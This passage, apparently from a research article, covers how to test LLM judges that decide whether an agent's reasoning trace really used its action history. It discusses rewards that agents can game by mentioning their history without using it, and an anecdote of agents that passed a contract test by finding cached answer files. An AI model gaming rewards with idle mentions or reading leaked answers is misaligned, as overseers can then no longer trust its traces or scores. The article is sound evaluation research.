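| Reward | Removed when calculating the reward | What a high reward indicates |
|---|---|---|
| HAR memory reward | Nothing | The trace mentions a past action |
| Legal issue score | Nothing | The reasoning matches the court's issues and conclusions |
| PrLM personalisation score | Nothing | The answer resembles answers written with a profile |
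| TraceLift uplift | The reasoning | The reasoning helps the executor succeed |
| Score with notes minus score without (Xiang and colleagues) | Notes about how memories apply | The notes help another agent answer |
| Outcome comparison in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* | The agent's memory | The memory helps the agent succeed |

PrLM's personalisation score and the HAR reward depend on textual signs of use. TraceLift tests whether the reasoning causally affects the executor, not whether the history affected the reasoning. If the shopping agent wrote "I have already set the size filter. I will click 'Price: low to high'" for an executor, the second sentence could produce all the uplift. Xiang and colleagues' system has a similar problem, because its reward measures the effect of the notes while the memories stay available.

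Comparing an agent's outcomes with and without its memory comes closest to testing whether its history affected what it did, although equal success rates don't rule out an effect.

The difference in success with and without the history would add little as a reward on its own in GRPO. If every attempt in a group has the history, the success rate without it is the same for all of them, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves an ordinary outcome reward. The difference matters more if it controls another reward, as the uplift controls the quality score in TraceLift. A developer could multiply the memory bonus by the history's effect on success, so a mention would earn nothing when the "Size: 42" label makes the record unnecessary. An agent could still earn the bonus for an idle mention if the history affected its action on that step in some other way.

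The extra runs would also take a lot of compute, and a few of them give only a rough estimate. Han and colleagues show that the variance of an uplift estimate from $K$ runs of each kind is at most $1/(2K)$, so with three runs the standard deviation can be as high as 0.41. If the history had no real effect but the estimate came out slightly positive, GRPO would again give advantages of +1 and −1 in a group of four right actions with two mentions. A negative estimate would reverse the signs, so these errors should roughly cancel over many steps. The HAR bonus favours the traces with a mention every time, so its errors don't cancel.

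## How can a history-use judge be tested and improved?

To test a history-use judge, a developer needs traces with known right answers. An experiment on the agent can supply those answers, but human readers can't, because they see only the text that the judge sees. The procedure below is a new and untested combination of parts from published work.

### Traces with known answers

The test set should contain traces that mention the history and use it, mention it without using it, use it without mentioning it, and do neither. The shopping agent can produce all four. When the app hides its active filters, the agent's choice between sorting by price and reopening the filter panel should depend on the filter entry in its record, but when the app displays "Size: 42", the entry should make no difference. The experimenter checks both expectations by rerunning each decision many times with and without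 the entry. She then reads the traces that the agent wrote with its full record and sorts them by whether they mention the filter.

A decision should be labeled "used" only if the history entry has a large effect on it. If the agent clicks "Price: low to high" in 95% of runs with the entry and 5% of runs without it, the entry influenced at least 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of the clicks in runs that had it. Almost every trace from those runs that ends in the click should therefore get the label. If the effect is moderate, the decision is better left out, because it is unclear which of its traces used the history.

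The label "not used" requires more runs. If the agent clicks the button 95% of the time in both versions, the measured difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for 20 runs of each version and about 4 points for 200.

A stricter label also requires the action to change in the right direction. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) checks whether a model's decision fits an intermediate result the model stated, both before and after researchers alter that result. The fit must hold after the alteration too, because the model could have reached its original decision by a shortcut. Likewise, the shopping agent should sort by price when its record shows that the filter is on, and reopen the panel when the record reads "Cleared the size filter".

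The experimenter should edit the history and let the agent write a new trace, rather than edit the sentence that a judge would quote. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) takes pairs of agent histories that differ in whether a file is locked and swaps the reasoning within each pair. In a version where the lock changed partway through, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 pairs when given the reasoning for an unlocked file. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the move in at most two pairs. But in another set of histories, editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the move in one pair. The trace as a whole carried the information, so editing only the obvious sentence would have missed it.

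### Scoring the judge blind

The judge should see the traces in random order, without the labels, and with exactly the information it would have in normal use. All the traces come from unedited records, so the judge can't guess a label from signs that a history was altered.

The developer should also set aside some decisions and not look at them while adjusting the judge's prompt. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories, where it matched the reference scores exactly 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them exactly 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

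Some test cases should be impossible to get right. If the judge sees only the trace, the record and the click, the experimenter can include pairs that are identical in all three but have different labels, because one comes from the app with the hidden filter and the other from the app with the visible label. A judge that gives definite and consistent verdicts must get one of each pair wrong, so a perfect score means that the labels have leaked. Wahi accidentally found a leak this way when his agents passed all 47 cases in a contract test, including one that wrongly required them to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. The agents had found cached files containing the answers, and they scored 68.1% without access to those files.

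The results should give two error rates. The *false credit rate* is the share of "not used" traces that the judge passes, and the *missed use rate* is the share of "used" traces that it fails. A single accuracy figure can hide both, as an invented example shows. Here the "judge" is a keyword search that passes every trace that mentions the filter:

| Kind of trace | Verdict | Balanced set | Unbalanced set |
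|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions and uses | Used (right) | 50 | 90 |
| Mentions, does not use | Used (false credit) | 50 | 10 |
| Uses silently | Not used (missed use) | 50 | 20 |
| Neither | Not used (right) | 50 | 80 |
| | Accuracy | 50% | 85% |

The keyword search appears accurate on the unbalanced set only because mention and use usually occur together in that set. If training then teaches the agent to mention the filter at every step, a mention no longer indicates use, and the 85% no longer applies.

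### Giving the judge the wrong history

A swap test checks whether the judge reads the record. The experimenter takes traces that the judge passed, replaces each record with one from another run, and runs the judge again. The new record should look plausible, such as one from the same shop in which the agent set a colour filter but no size filter. A trace containing "I have already set the size filter" then has no matching action in the record, so a judge that checks the record should no longer pass it. If 60 of 80 traces still pass, the judge based those 60 verdicts on how the traces read. The experimenter should also rerun the judge on some traces with their original records, to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

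*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ran a test of this kind on fact-checking judges. The judges received only evidence written for other claims, so they should have declined to decide, but one with nine billion parameters still ruled on 43 of 300 claims. Across the systems tested, most such verdicts were the same as the system's verdicts with the right evidence, and 63% to 81% matched the reference label. The judges probably relied on the claims themselves or on facts learned in training. A history-use judge could similarly approve a sentence because it sounds like something a careful agent would write.

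The wrong material can also make a judge report errors that don't exist. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave judges a plausible but wrong source document when they looked for errors in other models' answers. False error reports rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, which shows that the judges were reading the document.

A record with a missing entry makes a harder test than one with a swapped entry. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges a publisher's record of replacements and had them check whether cited documents were still in force. When the record was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some links from it, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention the missing links. A warning that the record was unverified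 or incomplete brought three of the four judges most of the way back to how they had performed without the record, including their false alarms.

A history-use judge should face the same test, with a few entries missing from its copy of the agent's record.

A judge that passes the swap test may still detect only whether a trace mentions its history. It can pass by noticing that a sentence has no matching history entry, without determining whether the agent's click depended on the entry.

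### Why the base rate matters

The same error rates can make a judge reliable in one setting and nearly useless in another. The rates that Mittal and Arike measured on single steps of mathematical solutions are a convenient illustration, although they concern broken logic and not the use of history. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 steps, of which 100 are broken:

| Judge | Broken steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if half the steps are broken |
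|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92 | 94 | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 103 | 45% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95 | 266 | 26% | 76% |

About three quarters of DeepSeek-V3.1's flags are false alarms, because sound steps outnumber broken ones nine to one. In general, if a share $b$ of steps is broken, and the judge flags a share $s$ of broken steps and a share $f$ of sound ones, the share of its flags that are right is

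$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The reliability of a "used" verdict also depends on how often history matters. Suppose history decides the action at 100 of 1,000 steps, and the judge labels 90 of those "used", along with 20% of the rest. It then gives 90 correct "used" verdicts and 180 false ones, so only a third are correct. On a test set where history decides the action in half the steps, 82% would be correct. The developer therefore needs to know both the judge's error rates and how often history matters in the agent's real work, which only experiments on the agent can show.

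### What the judge sees and what it has to write

Showing the judge more of the situation is probably the easiest improvement. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges on claims with and without the source text. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest didn't make up for a missing source.

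The HAR judge might improve in the same way if it could see the agent's screen, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

The prompt can also require the judge to support a "yes" by quoting the history entry it thinks the agent used, naming the action that entry ruled out, and pointing to where the trace connects the two. The judge could easily do all three for "I have already set the size filter, so I should not open the filter panel again". For "I have already set the size filter. I will click the menu", it would have to invent the connection, and a developer could see that it had. A "yes" under this prompt would show that the trace's text supports the claim of history use, but not that the entry caused the agent's choice.

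Similar requirements have helped a little. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, numbering a source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. No judge in the experiments here was asked to name the excluded action, so the value of doing so is a guess.

The judge should have the full trace when it decides. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) compared several ways of asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for evidence over 24,000 judgments. Asking for evidence and a verdict in the same call gave results close to ordinary judging. When a second call saw only the evidence extracted in the first, agreement with human preferences fell by 4 to 6 percentage points.

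A judge can also write down the right evidence and rule against it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases in which judges gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence. In most of these cases, the judge had just listed the evidence for the other side. Two open-weight judges listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

A judge may do slightly better if it gives its reasons before its score. Wahi rewrote his code-quality judge's scoring instructions four times without improving it, then had it give its reasons first. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories out of 54. That is only three more than with the original prompt, so chance could explain much of the improvement. Also, a tuned model rather than human experts supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

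*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses a procedure similar to the one described here to test whether an agent's memories make its responses unsafe. The judge lists each unsafe passage, checks whether the user's request already contained the same content, and cites any memory that supports the passage. A passage counts as memory-induced only if it is new and has a supporting memory. When computing time allows, the researchers also run the agent without its memory and require that response to be safe.

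Comparing the judge's labels with the reruns, case by case, would directly measure how often it gives false credit. But each case needs more than one run with the memory and one without. If the agent gives an unsafe response 30% of the time either way, a single pair of runs will make the memory look responsible in $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of cases.

### Letting a program check the log

A program can check quotations more reliably than a judge can. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice altered legal citations. In 92% of the hardest alterations that the models missed and that contained a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error. When told to base their verdicts on the page, the models caught more alterations, but the share of sound citations they rejected also rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

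For the shopping agent, the judge could give the number of the entry it relies on, and a program could confirm that the entry exists and contains the quoted words. The match shouldn't be too strict. Wahi used a program that required half the words to overlap, and it rejected correct quotations because they replaced standard phrases with an ellipsis.

If the program finds no such entry, it should overrule the judge. In *ProofPatch* (2026), an LLM judged whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions, and a proof checker supplied mechanical evidence. Adding the evidence to the judge's prompt left its accuracy about the same (0.840, compared with 0.845 without it). When the evidence could override the judge's verdicts, seven changed, five of them for the better. The gain was tiny over nearly 1,500 statements, but the judge already caught most of what the checker found.

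*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents that answer questions about a company's records, and it scores what they searched for, opened and cited without using a judge. Some questions ask what an employee could have known on a given date. Others ask whether an event would have happened without an earlier one, or whether something is missing from the records. For each question, rules specify which records the agent had to check and which it was not allowed to see. *GroundEval* scores the answer and the search separately, then multiplies the weighted average of the two scores by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the rate of lookups that break the rules. A lookup breaks the rules if the record was off limits to that employee or was created after the date in the question.

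In one case, the agent claimed that a page it had never opened did not exist. The page did exist. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the agent's response 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. Flynt's abstract contrasts these with a GroundEval score of 0.000, but that score covers only the answer. The search scored 0.273, and the combined score was 0.191. The judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, so the case doesn't show how they would have scored the response with the search log.

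The full test had 96 questions about a simulated company with 22,530 events, and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered them. Its answers scored higher without any tools on two of the three kinds of question:

| Question | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could this person have known? | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Would it have happened otherwise? | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
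| Is something missing? | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

These results come from one model and one artificial company, and Flynt notes that some questions may be answerable from their phrasing. The method also can rule out use but can't confirm it. A record can't have influenced the answer if the agent never opened it and had no other access to it, but an agent can open a record and ignore it. In another of Flynt's cases, the agent opened an incident ticket that listed the related message thread, didn't follow the link, and concluded that the events were unconnected.

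The shopping agent's history is already in its prompt, so no log records when it reads an entry. Flynt acknowledges that GroundEval can't check evidence that reaches the agent this way.

### Benchmarks that rely on the text

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots respect things a user said much earlier. In its opening example, a user says she is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Many turns later, she asks whether to start a popular new TV series. LLMs generated pairs like this, each with an early remark and a later message. The researchers removed pairs in which the remark and message had similar wording, and people checked that a helpful reply needed the early remark. The remaining pairs were then inserted into long conversations.

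The models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.1%, compared with 71.8% on an older set of questions about facts in the same kind of conversation. GPT-4o scored 21.1% by itself and between 14.9% and 17.2% with each of three dedicated memory systems. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

An LLM judge scores the replies, and its prompt counts a reply as correct if it "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the earlier remark. "Good luck with your exam! Yes, start the series tonight" acknowledges the remark and could pass without adapting to it. The judge agreed with two human annotators at 0.80 and 0.82, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.90, but all three were reading text. Li and colleagues also compared two judge models and found similar scores. Those scores are almost identical to the ones for the older factual questions, so the comparison seems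 to provide little evidence about the new questions.

Their design would suit an intervention well because each test has one inserted remark. A researcher could delete the remark, ask the same question and see whether the advice changes. If the chatbot recommends waiting until after the exam in one version and starting tonight in the other, it has used the remark, whether or not it mentions it.

*Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of Trace Utility Gain (TUG), which scores retrieved documents by how they appear in the model's trace. The first uses citations, and the second also asks the model to label each document as support, background or irrelevant. The third uses the similarity between the document and the trace, and the fourth has the model rate how much it relied on each document.

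The TUG paper tested whether high TUG scores go with correct answers, using three small models and five sets of questions. The citation version of TUG had rank correlations with correctness of 0.42 to 0.83, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.45 for the best older measures. TUG could therefore help a developer choose a search system.

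Correct answers don't show that the documents produced them. A model that can already name the capital of Germany without the documents, and cites a matching page, would score well on both measures. The citation version also gives no credit when the model declines to answer, so if the graders marked those cases wrong, that alone would create some correlation. Saleminezhad and colleagues leave the causal contribution of documents to future work, but they do report a figure relevant to idle mentions. When the models had to label their documents, they labeled 12.4% of the cited ones background or irrelevant.

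### Choosing between a judge and an experiment

| Method | What a positive result establishes | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the entry and the action it excludes | The trace gives the entry as a reason | A longer judge call | Requiring citations helped slightly in other tasks |
| Check the entry against the log | The agent did not invent it | Almost nothing | Few changed verdicts in formal mathematics |
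| Score the search log | The agent looked where it should | Writing rules for every task | One model in one simulated company |
| Rerun the decision without the entry | The decision depends on the entry | Tens or hundreds of agent runs | Many experiments, though few with a judge alongside |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's agent makes 10,000 decisions a week in which its trace mentions the history, and the developer wants to know how many of them depend on the history. 60% actually do. The judge passes 90% of the decisions that depend on the history and half of those that don't, and a judge call costs the same as one agent run. In this app, a history entry has either a large effect on a decision or none, so 20 runs with the relevant entry and 20 without it are enough to label a decision.

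Judging all 10,000 traces takes 10,000 units. The judge answers "used" for $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 74\%$ of them, 14 points above the true rate of 60%. Chance adds less than a point of error, so the figure looks precise even though it is wrong. Of the 7,400 traces the judge passes, 2,000 only mentioned their history.

The same money pays for interventions on 250 randomly chosen decisions, which give an estimate near 60% with a margin of error of about 6 points. Labelling the other 9,750 decisions the same way would take another 390,000 runs.

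For the same total, running more interventions narrows the margin of error more than adding the judge's verdicts does. Intervening on 100 decisions gives a margin of about 10 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 narrows it to about 9 and brings the total to 14,000 units. Using all 14,000 units on interventions would cover 350 decisions and narrow it to about 5. Adding the verdicts would be more worthwhile if a judge call took a small fraction of the compute of an agent run, or if the judge made fewer mistakes.

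The developer should therefore start with the 250 interventions and run the judge on the same traces, which adds only 250 units. This gives her the share of decisions that depend on history and shows that the judge falsely credits about half of the idle mentions, give or take 10 percentage points, so she would know not to use its verdict as a reward.

She might still want to check every trace automatically, for instance to catch references to steps the agent never took. She can use the judge to find each reference and a program to look it up in the log. If she later trains the agent on any of these signals, she has to repeat the interventions, because the old error rates may no longer hold.
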